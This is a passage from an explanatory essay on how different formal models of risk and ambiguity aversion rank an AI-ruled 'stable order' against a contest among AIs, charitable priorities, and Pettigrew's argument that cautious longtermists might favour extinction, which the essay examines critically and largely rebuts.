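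Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to improve the estimates themselves. Under an American terrorism insurance programme, the government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. For AI, one team would regularly write detailed disaster scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and costly each one was. In their mathematical model, under reasonable assumptions about costs, this gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone. They accept that it can't remove the deepest uncertainty. New scenarios might also widen the range of probabilities a society takes seriously before evidence narrows it, which would give an ambiguity-averse society more reason to avoid the contest.

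## Where the three rules part and when caution picks the gamble

A cautious society chooses the stable order in the running example whichever of the three rules it follows:

| Rule | Stable order | Contest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave utility, u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/50) | 0.181 | 0.001 | Stable order |
| REU, r(p) = p² | 10 | −5.5 | Stable order |
| Alpha-maximin, α = 1/4 | 10 | 8.75 | Stable order |

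The rules agree partly because the stable order in the example has no risk or ambiguity. The next table shows three changes to the stable order, with the contest unchanged. Each entry gives the stable order's new value and the resulting choice.

| New stable order | Concave utility | REU | Alpha-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with probability 0.9, −80 with probability 0.1 | −0.099, contest | 1, stable order | 10, stable order |
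| Expected value anywhere from −5 to 25 | 0.144, stable order | 2.5, stable order | 2.5, contest |
| A sure −10 | −0.221, contest | −10, contest | −10, contest |

### A hidden danger in the stable order

Suppose first that life under the AI ruler would probably be better than we assumed, with a score of 20, but that there is a 10 percent chance of −80, which is worse than the lasting misery in the contest. The average score is still 10.

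The society with concave utility now chooses the gamble. Falling from 0 to −50 lowers its utility by 1.72, and falling another 30 points lowers it by a further 2.23. The 10 percent chance of −80 therefore subtracts 0.40 from the stable order's expected utility, more than the 0.30 that the likely score of 20 adds.

The society with REU keeps the stable order because the worst ending of each option has the same weight, 0.19. That ending scores −80 under the stable order and −50 under the contest, so the 30-point difference lowers the stable order's value by only 5.7 relative to the contest. The stable order's likely score of 20 has a weight of 0.81 and adds 16.2, while the contest's chance of flourishing adds only 4.

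With the likely score still at 20, the society with concave utility switches to the contest when the bad ending scores below about −69, and the society with REU switches when it scores below about −114. A more cautious REU society, with r(p) = p⁵, would already choose the contest at −80, though only by half a point.

The alpha-maximin society doesn't react, because it knows the stable order's probabilities and so values the order at its average. It would be just as content with a 90 percent chance of 100 and a 10 percent chance of −800. This rule is therefore not enough for anyone who worries about large known risks as well as unknown probabilities.

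Every CARA utility function favours the contest here, but not every concave one does. For example, a society that placed no value on gains above a score of 20 would have a concave utility function, and it would value the stable order at 10 and the contest at −1.

### A ruler nobody understands

In the second version, people would score either 25 or −5 under the AI ruler, and nobody can say how likely either is. The expected value could then be anything from −5 to 25. With α = 1/4, the stable order is worth

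0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × (−5) = 2.5,

which is less than the contest's 8.75. A much narrower range would have been enough. If the stable order's expected value lay between 7 and 13, this society would value it at 8.5 and would still choose the contest.

With the wider range, the contest scores higher at every value of α, because its lowest and highest expected values are both higher (2.5 versus −5 and 27.5 versus 25). The society had preferred the stable order only because it knew what it would get. In reality, the odds under an AI ruler may be no clearer than the odds in a contest.

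The other two rules require a single probability for each ending. If 25 and −5 are assigned equal probability, both rules still favour the stable order. REU also values the stable order at 2.5, but the REU society compares that with −5.5 for the contest.

### A safe option worse than extinction

When the stable order is worth a sure −10, all three societies gamble. Their attitudes to risk haven't changed, but the safe option is now bad enough that they prefer the contest. More cautious societies might still choose the stable order. The contest is worth −12.8 with r(p) = p³, and its certainty equivalent is about −13 with concave utility and 20 in place of 50 in the formula, both below −10. Under alpha-maximin, the contest is better at every α, since even the pessimistic assignment gives it an expected value of 2.5.

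The three societies switch to the gamble at different points as the sure score of a stable order falls. The alpha-maximin society gambles once the score is below 8.75, the society with concave utility once it is below about 0.06, and the REU society once it is below −5.5. At a sure score of 5, the alpha-maximin society would therefore gamble while the other two would choose the stable order, even though all three are cautious and accept the same scores. These switching points depend on how cautious we made each society, so they don't show that one rule is always more cautious than another.

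### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak asks how caution should affect people who want to do as much good as possible with their money. She compares three kinds of programme. A steady improvement, such as giving cash to poor families, is almost certain to do a small amount of good. "Existential insurance", such as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, reduces a small chance of something terrible. An "existential lottery ticket", such as a project to settle Mars, increases a small chance of something wonderful.

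To isolate the effect of caution, she supposes that each of the three programmes adds 1 point of expected utility. The bad event scores −100, the good event 100, and anything else 0. The insurance cuts the probability of the bad event by 0.01, the lottery ticket raises the probability of the good event by 0.01, and the steady improvement adds slightly more than 1 point if neither event happens.

Suppose that the bad and good events each start with a 5 percent chance. To add ambiguity, suppose also that the insurance and the lottery ticket might change those chances by anything from 0 to 2 percentage points. The next table shows how much each programme is worth to societies with different attitudes. The last column combines two kinds of caution using Buchak's method, calculating REU under each probability assignment and then applying alpha-maximin to the results.

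| Programme | Risk-neutral | REU, r(p) = p² | Alpha-maximin, α = 1/4 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.91 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 1 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Caution about risk favours the insurance because the insurance adds points where things are going worst. Concave utility produces the same ranking. Ambiguity aversion favours the steady improvement because nobody is sure how well the other two options would work. It doesn't distinguish between those two because, under alpha-maximin, it doesn't matter whether the uncertain points come in a good world or a bad one.

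Buchak finds it surprising that no attitude to risk alone puts the steady improvement first. Risk-averse people prefer the insurance, and people who like risk prefer the lottery ticket. Someone who wants to be sure of doing some good must be ambiguity averse or have another reason. When someone is averse to both risk and ambiguity, the ranking depends on which aversion is stronger. In the table the two nearly cancel out, and raising α from 0.25 to 0.3 would put the insurance first again.

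Many people don't fit any column of the table. They give extra weight to small chances of winning and of disaster, so they might buy both the insurance and the lottery ticket.

The stable order resembles insurance because it removes the contest's chances of extinction and lasting misery. But it also gives up the chance of flourishing, whereas Buchak's insurance leaves the chance of the good event unchanged. The stable order is 10 points better than extinction and 60 points better than lasting misery, which gives it an average gain of 13 points over the contest. It is also 90 points worse than flourishing, which gives it an average loss of 18. Overall, society does 5 points worse on average under the stable order.

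The contest is like Buchak's lottery ticket, except that the ticket leaves the chance of the bad event unchanged, while the contest adds chances of extinction and misery that the stable order avoids. If the stable order has a hidden 10 percent chance of −80, however, the contest also works as insurance, because its worst outcome is only −50. The society with concave utility chose the contest for this reason.

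Neither option is a steady improvement. A concession that raised the score of everyday life under the AI ruler from 10 to 11 would be closer to one.

A society already in the contest could still choose between making the worst outcome less likely and making the best one more likely. Suppose one policy would shift one percentage point of probability from lasting misery to extinction, perhaps by preventing AIs from using threats against people. Another would shift half a percentage point from extinction to flourishing. Each raises the expected value by 0.5 points, but with r(p) = p², the first is worth 0.9 points and the second only 0.2.

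### When caution reduces spending on prevention

Economists have known for decades that more cautious people don't always spend more on preventing disasters. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes it less likely. A sprinkler system is self-insurance against fire, and a stronger lock is self-protection against burglary. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* extends the distinction to countries that spend money on their own security when no insurer will cover them.

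*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) showed that greater risk aversion always raises spending on self-insurance but doesn't always raise spending on self-protection. For example, suppose the future will score either 100 or 0, with equal chances. Society can cut the chance of disaster from 0.50 to 0.44 by giving up 5 points in every outcome, which would make the possible scores 95 and −5.

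A risk-neutral society pays, because

0.56 × 95 + 0.44 × (−5) = 51,

which is more than 50. A cautious society with u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/20) refuses, since paying lowers its expected utility from 0.50 to 0.43. The smaller chance of disaster adds only 0.06 to its expected utility. But if the disaster happens anyway, losing another 5 points costs 0.28, and the 44 percent chance of that takes away 0.125. Giving up 5 points in the good outcome costs almost nothing.

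Paying would raise the average and reduce the variance from 2,500 to 2,464. The cautious society still refuses because it cares most about how bad the worst case is, and paying makes the worst case worse.

The result depends on how likely the disaster is. The next table gives the most that three societies would pay for the same reduction of 6 percentage points:

| Chance of disaster | Risk-neutral | Concave utility, u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/20) | REU, r(p) = p² |
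|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 4 percent | 6 | 16.5 | 11.2 |
| From 50 to 44 percent | 6 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| From 80 to 74 percent | 6 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Both kinds of caution raise the amount society will give up to reduce the risk when disaster is unlikely, and lower it when disaster is very likely. This is because a likely disaster will probably happen even after the sacrifice, while the same sacrifice removes most of the danger when disaster is unlikely. The two kinds disagree in the middle row, where the REU society would give up 5 points and the society with concave utility would not.

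Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, survey attempts to find the probability of loss at which the effect reverses. For a quadratic utility function, it is one half. Below that, making the loss less likely also reduces the variance, while above it, doing so increases the variance. For other functions, the answer depends on prudence, which means disliking a given spread of outcomes more when one is badly off. The CARA curve has this property. A prudent person wants to keep some wealth in reserve for the bad outcome, which is a reason not to spend it on prevention.

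Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, give a condition under which caution raises spending. Let L be the size of the loss and p the chance of it that remains after a risk-neutral person has spent what they think best. A risk-averse person whose prudence doesn't increase with wealth spends more than that if their absolute prudence at the bad outcome is at most

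(1 − 2p) / (pL).

Absolute prudence is −u‴/u″, where u‴ measures how fast the curvature of the utility function changes. The cautious society in the example has a constant prudence of 1/20, so with a loss of 100, the condition holds if p is at most one in seven. The gentler curve from the running example has a prudence of 1/50, and the condition holds if p is at most one in four. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so caution might also raise spending at somewhat higher probabilities.

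Li and Dionne note that very few real risks have a probability of one half or more, so for most catastrophes caution should lead to more prevention. AI might be an exception. Experts' estimates vary so widely that two equally cautious governments could disagree about prevention. In the running example, the contest has an 80 percent chance of ending in extinction or misery, so a society already in it could be in the range where caution reduces spending on prevention.

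The result also depends on when society makes the sacrifice. As Courbage and colleagues explain, Mario Menegatti found in 2009 that prudence has the opposite effect if people spend on prevention before the danger arrives. At a loss probability of one half, a prudent person then spends more than a risk-neutral one. Suppose the society in the example gives up 5 points today, when its score is a comfortable 50, and the future will still be either 100 or 0. If it adds up the utilities of the two periods, the sacrifice lowers today's utility by 0.02 and the lower risk adds 0.06 to expected future utility. The society would give up as many as 10.9 points, compared with 2.5 in the earlier case.

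Extinction is a special case for a similar reason, because nobody would be left to be poorer for what society spent on prevention. If the disaster in the example scores 0 whether or not society has paid, paying raises the cautious society's expected utility from 0.50 to 0.56, so it pays. Caution is a better reason to refuse when people would survive the disaster and have to live with what was done to prevent it. For example, a government might build a surveillance system to catch dangerous AIs. If an AI took control anyway, it could use that system against people, leaving them worse off.

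Self-insurance avoids this problem if it works. Suppose society could give up 5 points in every outcome to raise the bad result by 10, leaving it with either 95 or 5. The average stays at 50, but the cautious society's expected utility rises from 0.50 to 0.61. Legal protections that would survive a change of ruler might work this way. But Courbage and colleagues report that the effect of caution becomes uncertain again if the protection might fail, because the worst case is then to make the sacrifice and get nothing for it. A shelter that takes 5 points and works one time in ten would cut the chance of disaster only from 50 to 45 percent, even if it saved everything when it worked, so the cautious society would refuse it.

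### Caution about the world or about one's own contribution

People who want to improve the world often say that reducing the risk of extinction is too much of a gamble, because their money or work will almost certainly make no difference. They are being cautious about how much of the result will be due to them, whereas we have applied the three rules to a society's caution about how the world will turn out.

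In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call the second kind difference-making risk aversion. They imagine Evie, who has $1,000 to give away. If she donates to reduce extinction risk, there might be a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance that the money saves humanity. A donation to a health charity is much more likely to help someone. Evie prefers the health charity even though it does less good in expectation. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Greaves agreed that someone who wants to be sure of making a difference should avoid work on extinction risk, since one person's contribution will hardly ever change the outcome.

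Evie's reason, though, concerns the spread of results from the donation and has little to do with the spread of possible futures for humanity. If Evie were cautious about humanity's future, the chance of extinction might be a reason to try to prevent it. Greaves and colleagues add that this second kind of caution can count for or against trying to prevent extinction, and Pettigrew argues that it can even favour extinction.

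They object that difference-making caution can lead people to choose what is worse for the world. In their example, a coin toss determines how good the world will be. The amount by which option B improves on 20 can vary, and we can set it at 5:

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
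| B | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Someone who applies r(p) = p² to the difference they make values A at 10 and B at 6.25, so they choose A. But A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, while B gives it an even chance of 10 or 25. B stochastically dominates A, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given score and more likely to reach some. Someone who applied the same risk function to the world's score would value A at 12.5 and B at 13.75 and choose B.

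The problem gets worse when several people act this way. Greaves and colleagues describe two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small harm, which we can set at half a life. Each risky project has an even chance of saving four lives or none, and exactly one of the two will succeed. With r(p) = p², each donor values the safe project at 1.5 and the risky one at 1, so both choose the safe one and together do good worth three lives. If both had chosen the risky one, they would certainly have saved four.

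Two countries that funded rival methods of making AI safe could be in the same position. If exactly one method will work, backing both guarantees success, but each country faces an even chance that its own money achieves nothing. Ambiguity aversion can create the same problem, because each country might avoid a method whose odds nobody knows, even if together they could cover every possibility.

Rio and Renzo could avoid the bad result by being cautious about the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should stop at two people. Extending the group to everyone seems to lead back to caution about the world.

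They don't claim that difference-making caution is always wrong. A person might reasonably want their life to include a clear moral achievement, and years of work on a disaster that would never have happened might not provide one. But they doubt that this defence helps people whose aim is benevolence. If someone finds meaning in making the world better, it is odd to seek that meaning by choosing what is worse for the world.

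Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* examines how much the distinction matters in practice by comparing charitable projects under several kinds of caution. It includes two types of project to reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's future. The riskier type could do more good than the safer type, but it is more likely to fail or make things worse.

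The table gives some of the results for projects whose effects last between 10,000 and 100,000 years, alongside two other charitable causes. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good for every $1,000 spent, and each further point means ten times as much. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units can differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

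| Project | Risk-neutral | REU applied to the world | The same REU with strong ambiguity aversion | REU applied to the difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential-risk project | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Safer existential-risk project | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The riskier project ranks first under caution about the world but last under caution about one's own contribution, which makes even the safer project worse than doing nothing. It doesn't take much caution to get this result. Suppose a donor can either save 10 people for certain or take a gamble that might save 1,000. A risk-neutral donor gambles if the chance of success is above 1 percent. Rethink Priorities finds that a donor who requires at least 3 percent would reject every existential-risk project in the comparison. A risk function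 of about p to the power 1.3 would fit that donor, which is far less cautious than the p² used here.

The scores depend heavily on what counts as making a difference. In the last column, a project succeeds only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In another of Rethink Priorities' models, lowering the probability of a catastrophe also counts. The safer project then keeps its score of 4 even with strong ambiguity aversion, while the riskier one falls to −5 because it might raise the probability instead.

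Rethink Priorities describes its models as works in progress, and many of the inputs are guesses. The models also leave out futures full of suffering. The exact scores are therefore weak evidence about where to donate, but they show that two people who both call themselves cautious can rank the same projects in opposite orders.

A government that is cautious about its own contribution also has to decide what would happen if it did nothing. Suppose that the contest is already under way and the government could end it by accepting the stable order. Compared with doing nothing, that would make the world 90 points worse with probability 0.2, 10 points better with probability 0.7 and 60 points better with probability 0.1. With r(p) = p², this difference is worth

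−90 + 0.64 × 100 + 0.01 × 50 = −25.5,

so the government lets the contest continue. If the stable order were already in place, starting a contest would be worth −15.5, and the government would leave the order alone. A government that applied the same risk function to the world would choose the stable order in both cases.

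## The argument that risk aversion favours extinction over survival

If humanity survives for a very long time, life could become wonderful, or so miserable that extinction would have been better. Someone who cares most about the worst possibilities might therefore prefer early extinction to that gamble. Pettigrew (2022) makes this argument formally in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, which the philosophy journal *The Monist* published in 2024.

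Pettigrew doesn't advise anyone to act on this argument. In the abstract of the published version, he describes it as a challenge to longtermism, the view that the world should give top priority to securing a long future for humanity and improving the lives in it. As Wilkinson explains in *The unexpected value of the future* (2022), one common case for longtermism rests on three claims. A life matters equally whenever someone lives it, the value of an outcome is the total value of the lives in it, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive now, so a tiny improvement in its prospects can outweigh large benefits today.

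Pettigrew grants the claims about value and attacks the one about expected value. His argument has four premises:

1. The right choice for a person is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given some of the person's own attitudes and some values that morality supplies.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which can give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.
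3. People should use their own probabilities and attitudes to risk, if these are reasonable, but morality determines how good each outcome is.
4. As things stand, a moderately cautious person who chooses in this way should help to hasten extinction.

If all four claims are true, moderately cautious people who want to do good should work towards human extinction. A further argument, based on other people's attitudes to risk, extends this conclusion to people who aren't cautious themselves.

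To support the second premise, Pettigrew imagines Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. Like Buchak's Bob, Sheila could reasonably prefer seeing 49 new species for certain to an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Pettigrew's earlier proposal moves caution into the utilities of outcomes. Replacing REU with that proposal wouldn't avoid the conclusion, because the two always lead to the same choices.

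### Three ways to spend the money

The fourth premise depends on a numerical model. In the model, a wealthy donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund works to prevent extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end to humanity. There are four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | What happens | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
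|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | Ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre | A long future of mixed quality, or a shorter happy one | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | Ten billion people at a time suffer terribly for a billion years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

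The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, which makes the other three futures more likely in proportion to their existing probabilities. The Quiet End Foundation does the reverse. Lowering the chance of extinction therefore also makes lasting misery slightly more likely.

Longtermists generally expect a happy future to be much more likely than a miserable one, and Pettigrew makes it 100 times as likely. Wilkinson justifies such optimism by arguing that future people will probably try to make their descendants happy and will have better technology for doing so. *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), a blog post with an earlier version of the argument, is less optimistic about whether efforts to help will work as intended. For example, researchers who imagine terrible uses of AI in order to prevent them might give someone a blueprint for them.

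With these numbers, expected utility theory favours survival. A donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years in expectation. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness, which would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

### Why caution reverses the order

Now suppose that the donor is cautious, with r(p) = p^1.5, which is less risk-averse than the p² in the running example. Someone with this risk function would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none as much as seeing about 35 for certain.

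The happy future is the best outcome, so its weight is simply its transformed probability, (10^−5)^1.5, or about 3 × 10^−8. Its probability was 10^−5, so caution has cut its weight by a factor of more than 300. The miserable future is the worst outcome, and its weight is

1 − (1 − 10^−7)^1.5 ≈ 1.5 × 10^−7,

which is half as much again as its probability. The happy future used to have 100 times the weight of the miserable one, but now the miserable one has nearly five times the weight of the happy one.

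We can use the model to calculate how a donation to the Quiet End Foundation would change the value of the future under each rule, in millions of happy years.

| Effect of the donation | Expected utility | REU, r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Happy future less likely | −1,010 | −4.8 |
| Mediocre future less likely | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Miserable future less likely | +10.1 | +15.2 |
| Total | −1,001 | +8.9 |

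Most of the change comes from the first row. Caution raises the value of preventing misery by only half, but it removes nearly all the value of a small chance of something wonderful. A donation to the Happy Future Fund has almost exactly the opposite effects, so the cautious donor ranks it below doing nothing.

The same donor would also prefer certain extinction to doing nothing, which has a risk-weighted value of about −1.1 × 10^12. Risk aversion therefore has much more influence in the model than the small donations suggest.

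### How much caution is needed

To calculate when the order reverses, let p be the probability of the happy future, s the probability of the miserable one and r(p) = p^k. For now, we ignore the mediocre future and treat extinction as worth nothing, since its value is tiny compared with the two extremes.

Suppose that a charity prevents some extinction and so raises both p and s by a small fraction e. The weight on the happy future rises from p^k to (p(1 + e))^k, a gain of about kep^k. The weight on the miserable future is 1 − (1 − s)^k, or about ks when s is small, so it rises by about kes. The two futures are equally far from zero in value, so the charity does more harm than good when

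p^k < s.

With Pettigrew's probabilities, this means 10^(−5k) must be smaller than 10^−7, so k must be above 1.4. Including the mediocre future raises the threshold only to about 1.41.

The threshold depends on how likely the two extreme futures are, even if one stays 100 times as likely as the other:

| Chance of the happy future | Chance of the miserable future | k above which extinction is favoured | Value of an even chance of 100 species or none at that k |
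|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.4 | 38 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 | 31 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 | 7.7 | 0.5 |

Someone who considers a wonderful future fairly likely would have to be extraordinarily cautious to favour extinction. According to Mogensen's *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024), Buchak has suggested a rough limit on how cautious a reasonable person can be. Giving the worse half of the possible outcomes five times the weight of the better half would be close to that limit, and corresponds to a k of about 2.6 for risk functions of this form. If a happy future has more than about a 5 percent chance and a miserable one is 100 times less likely, even someone that cautious would favour survival. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore applies mainly to people who think both extremes are very unlikely.

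Concave utility can also favour extinction, but whether it does depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Under the curve from the running example, a future that scores −100 counts about 7.4 times as much as one that scores 100. A society with that curve would favour survival if the happy future was more than 7.4 times as likely as the miserable one, whether the chances were one in ten or one in a million. To favour extinction when the happy future was 100 times as likely, it would need a much steeper curve, with a number below about 22 instead of 50 in the formula.

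### Where the result breaks

Pettigrew tests the model by changing its numbers. He raises the chance of extinction from one in 100 to one in 50, the figure on Metaculus in August 2022, and to one in six, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate. He also lets the charities change that chance by anything from one in ten million to one in 100. The Quiet End Foundation still comes out ahead when k is 1.5 or more, as expected, because the condition p^k < s includes neither the chance of extinction nor the amount by which the charities change it.

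Changes in the value of the happy future matter more. Great art, science and philosophy might make a flourishing world better beyond the pleasure people take in them, and a miserable world might contain nothing that is bad in a corresponding way. Pettigrew finds that at k = 1.5 the result reverses if these goods multiply the happy future's value by more than about 2.5. At k = 1.6 the factor has to be about 8. These limits come from graphs, and solving the equations gives slightly higher values of 2.9 and 9. On either set of figures, a small increase in risk aversion can offset a large increase in the happy future's value.

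The result is least secure when the charities also try to improve the future. Pettigrew supposes that both spend some of their money on making better futures more likely if humanity survives. This multiplies the odds of the mediocre future relative to misery by n, a measure of the charities' success, and the odds of the happy future relative to misery by 2n. Since the mediocre future already has a probability of about 99 percent, the chance of the happy future roughly doubles and the chance of misery is roughly divided by n.

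At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks above the Quiet End Foundation almost as soon as n rises above 1. At k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it still ranks higher at n = 9. Pettigrew concludes that a very risk-averse longtermist would have to shift a great deal of effort towards improving the future before survival work became worthwhile again.

But more caution can't extend this much further. Even at k = 3, the Quiet End Foundation falls behind when n reaches about 10, because the mediocre future then matters more than either extreme. The original model has the same limit if misery is less likely than Pettigrew assumes. If the chance of misery were one in 100 million, k would have to be about 1.95 to favour extinction. At one in a billion, k would have to be about 230, and someone that cautious would give up almost any chance of a gain to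 avoid the slightest risk. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one-in-ten-million chance of a billion years of misery from a one-in-a-billion chance.

Pettigrew never varies the value of the mediocre future by itself, though the conclusion depends on that value. Its value of 10^11, spread over a billion years and ten billion people, makes an average year of life worth a hundred-millionth of an extraordinarily happy one. If that future were seven times as valuable, someone with k = 1.5 would favour survival. With k = 2, it would have to be about ten times as valuable, and an average year of life in it would still be worth only around a ten-millionth of an extraordinarily happy one. So anyone who thinks an ordinary long future for humanity would be even modestly good has a strong reason to reject the fourth premise.

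### Preventing misery without ending humanity

Even a person who accepts all the numbers has options other than making extinction more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue that it may be more effective to work directly against whatever could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. For a given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to raise the chance of the mediocre or happy future than the chance of extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk, because both of those futures are better than extinction.

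Pettigrew's numbers strengthen this reply. The Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, but it lowers the chance of misery by only about one in a trillion. Nearly all the probability it moves comes from the mediocre future. For the donor with k = 1.5, a charity that lowered the chance of misery by the same amount but made the mediocre future more likely, rather than extinction, would be worth about 15 million happy years, compared with 8.9 million for the Quiet End Foundation. That charity would be the better choice even if it were only six tenths as effective at preventing misery.

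Someone could answer that direct prevention won't last. A government might remove one threat of totalitarianism and face another a thousand years later, whereas extinction would rule out misery for good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that such threats are hard to eliminate, but they doubt that anyone could hasten extinction without making misery more likely.

People are unlikely to choose extinction peacefully. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, expects it to fail because it would need everyone to take part and nobody to have a child by accident. The more realistic routes to extinction involve disasters such as war, severe climate change or dangerous AI. These might instead leave survivors in a poorer, more violent world, and an advanced AI might take all power from people without killing them.

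A very small risk of lasting misery would defeat the argument. If an attempt that raised the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 also raised the chance of lasting misery by more than about one in 1.7 trillion, the donor with k = 1.5 would be better off doing nothing. For the argument to hold, the attempt would have to be at least about 17 million times as likely to cause extinction as to cause lasting misery. It is hard to imagine how anyone could be that sure of the outcome of a war or an AI disaster.

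These replies don't show that survival is better than extinction for a cautious person. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether an earlier extinction would be better if people could choose it directly. They deny that people have that choice, which is enough to stop us drawing practical advice from Pettigrew's model.

### Rejecting the rule or the theory of value

Many readers will think that a theory which favours ending humanity must be mistaken. In the published paper's longer abstract, Pettigrew predicts that many will blame the theory's consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes determines what we should do, or its theory of value. He remains undecided about what to conclude. Mogensen reads him as casting doubt on the whole method of combining a theory of value with a decision theory and accepting whatever they imply.

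One way to change the theory of value is to say that humanity's existence is good in itself, even when people are unhappy. In Pettigrew's model, someone with k = 1.5 would favour survival if every long future were better by 6 × 10^11, which is less than a ten-millionth of the happy future's value. This small bonus is enough because humanity is very likely to survive in the model, so risk aversion hardly reduces the bonus's weight.

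Pettigrew doubts there is any such bonus. In his view, people's existence matters because they can love one another, create things and make each other happy, and in the miserable future they never do. He gives a similar answer to those who appeal to what most people want, or to what we owe past generations for their sacrifices. They hoped for a future that was good on the whole, and a billion years of misery would disappoint them. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* also argues against views that give humanity's existence a value beyond the welfare of the people in it.

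Counting animals or artificial minds doesn't clearly help either, because they could suffer in the worst future as well as flourish in the best one. Pettigrew notes that human lives have improved greatly over the past few centuries, while the lives of farm animals have become much worse and their numbers have grown.

Others object to the decision rule. Wilkinson points to several arguments that anyone who adds up welfare across people but isn't neutral about risk must give up some very plausible principle. People who agree with Snowden that choices for others should maximise expected welfare would also reject the rule Pettigrew's argument uses, though they could still be cautious with their own lives.

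Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case that makes the rule itself look strange. There is a 70 percent chance that our planet and a nearby one, where civilisation has yet to emerge, will both become utopias. Otherwise, both will become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. Someone with r(p) = p² values this gamble at −2 for each planet and so would prefer our planet to be extinct. Humanity can end itself now, or wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there as well. The technology needed to do this has an even chance of working.

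| Plan | Possible results | REU, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | Other planet a utopia (70%) or a dystopia (30%) | −2 |
| Wait, then end both if possible | Utopia (35%), both extinct (50%), dystopia (15%) | −15.5 |

Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia and gives humanity a chance to prevent a gamble that it considers unacceptable. Yet the rule ranks waiting far below extinction now. The plan to wait would be worth 0 if humanity knew that the technology would work and −2 if it knew that the technology wouldn't, but it is worth −15.5 when humanity doesn't know. The value is this low because waiting also halves the chance of a utopia, from 70 to 35 percent, which reduces the utopia's weight under the rule from 0.49 to about 0.12.

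Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon REU. The argument does show that wanting to avoid great risks differs from wanting to avoid great suffering. Someone who mainly wanted to prevent suffering would have a reason to wait.

Critics also objected that almost anyone would consider it insane to destroy the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of dystopia when a wonderful future was far more likely. If REU appeals to us because it fits ordinary caution, that reaction counts heavily against it. Pettigrew replied that expected utility theory has implausible results here too, since it can favour a minuscule rise in the chance of a billion-year future over saving a million lives. He also suggested that ordinary people might be rejecting his theory of value. One critic answered that people can think the worst futures are as bad as the best ones are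 good without sharing that theory.

Unlike the critics' example, Pettigrew's model gives a wonderful future only a one-in-100,000 chance, although a terrible one is less likely still. If a wonderful future were likely in absolute terms, moderate caution would favour survival. The critics' objection is therefore better evidence about people's hopes for the future than about whether REU matches their caution.

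### What follows for the stable order and the contest

In the running example, only the contest includes an outcome worse than extinction. A cautious society with r(p) = p² would prefer extinction to the contest, but the stable order to both. Pettigrew's argument gives such a society no reason to seek extinction as long as the stable order is available.

The worst outcome might instead come from the stable order. A billion years of misery requires something that keeps people miserable, and a ruler with lasting control could do that more reliably than rivals who are still fighting. Pettigrew suggests that people in his miserable future might be slaves of a small oligarchy, which is closer to a stable order than to a contest. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes how longtermists have shifted their attention from events that would kill everyone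 towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power.

Suppose that the stable order had a 90 percent chance of a score of 20 and a 10 percent chance of −100. We can combine this version with the original contest, or with one in which the 10 percent chance of misery becomes a further chance of extinction. With r(p) = p², the values are:

| Where an outcome worse than extinction is possible | Stable order | Extinction | Contest | Highest value |
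|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the contest | 10 | 0 | −5.5 | Stable order |
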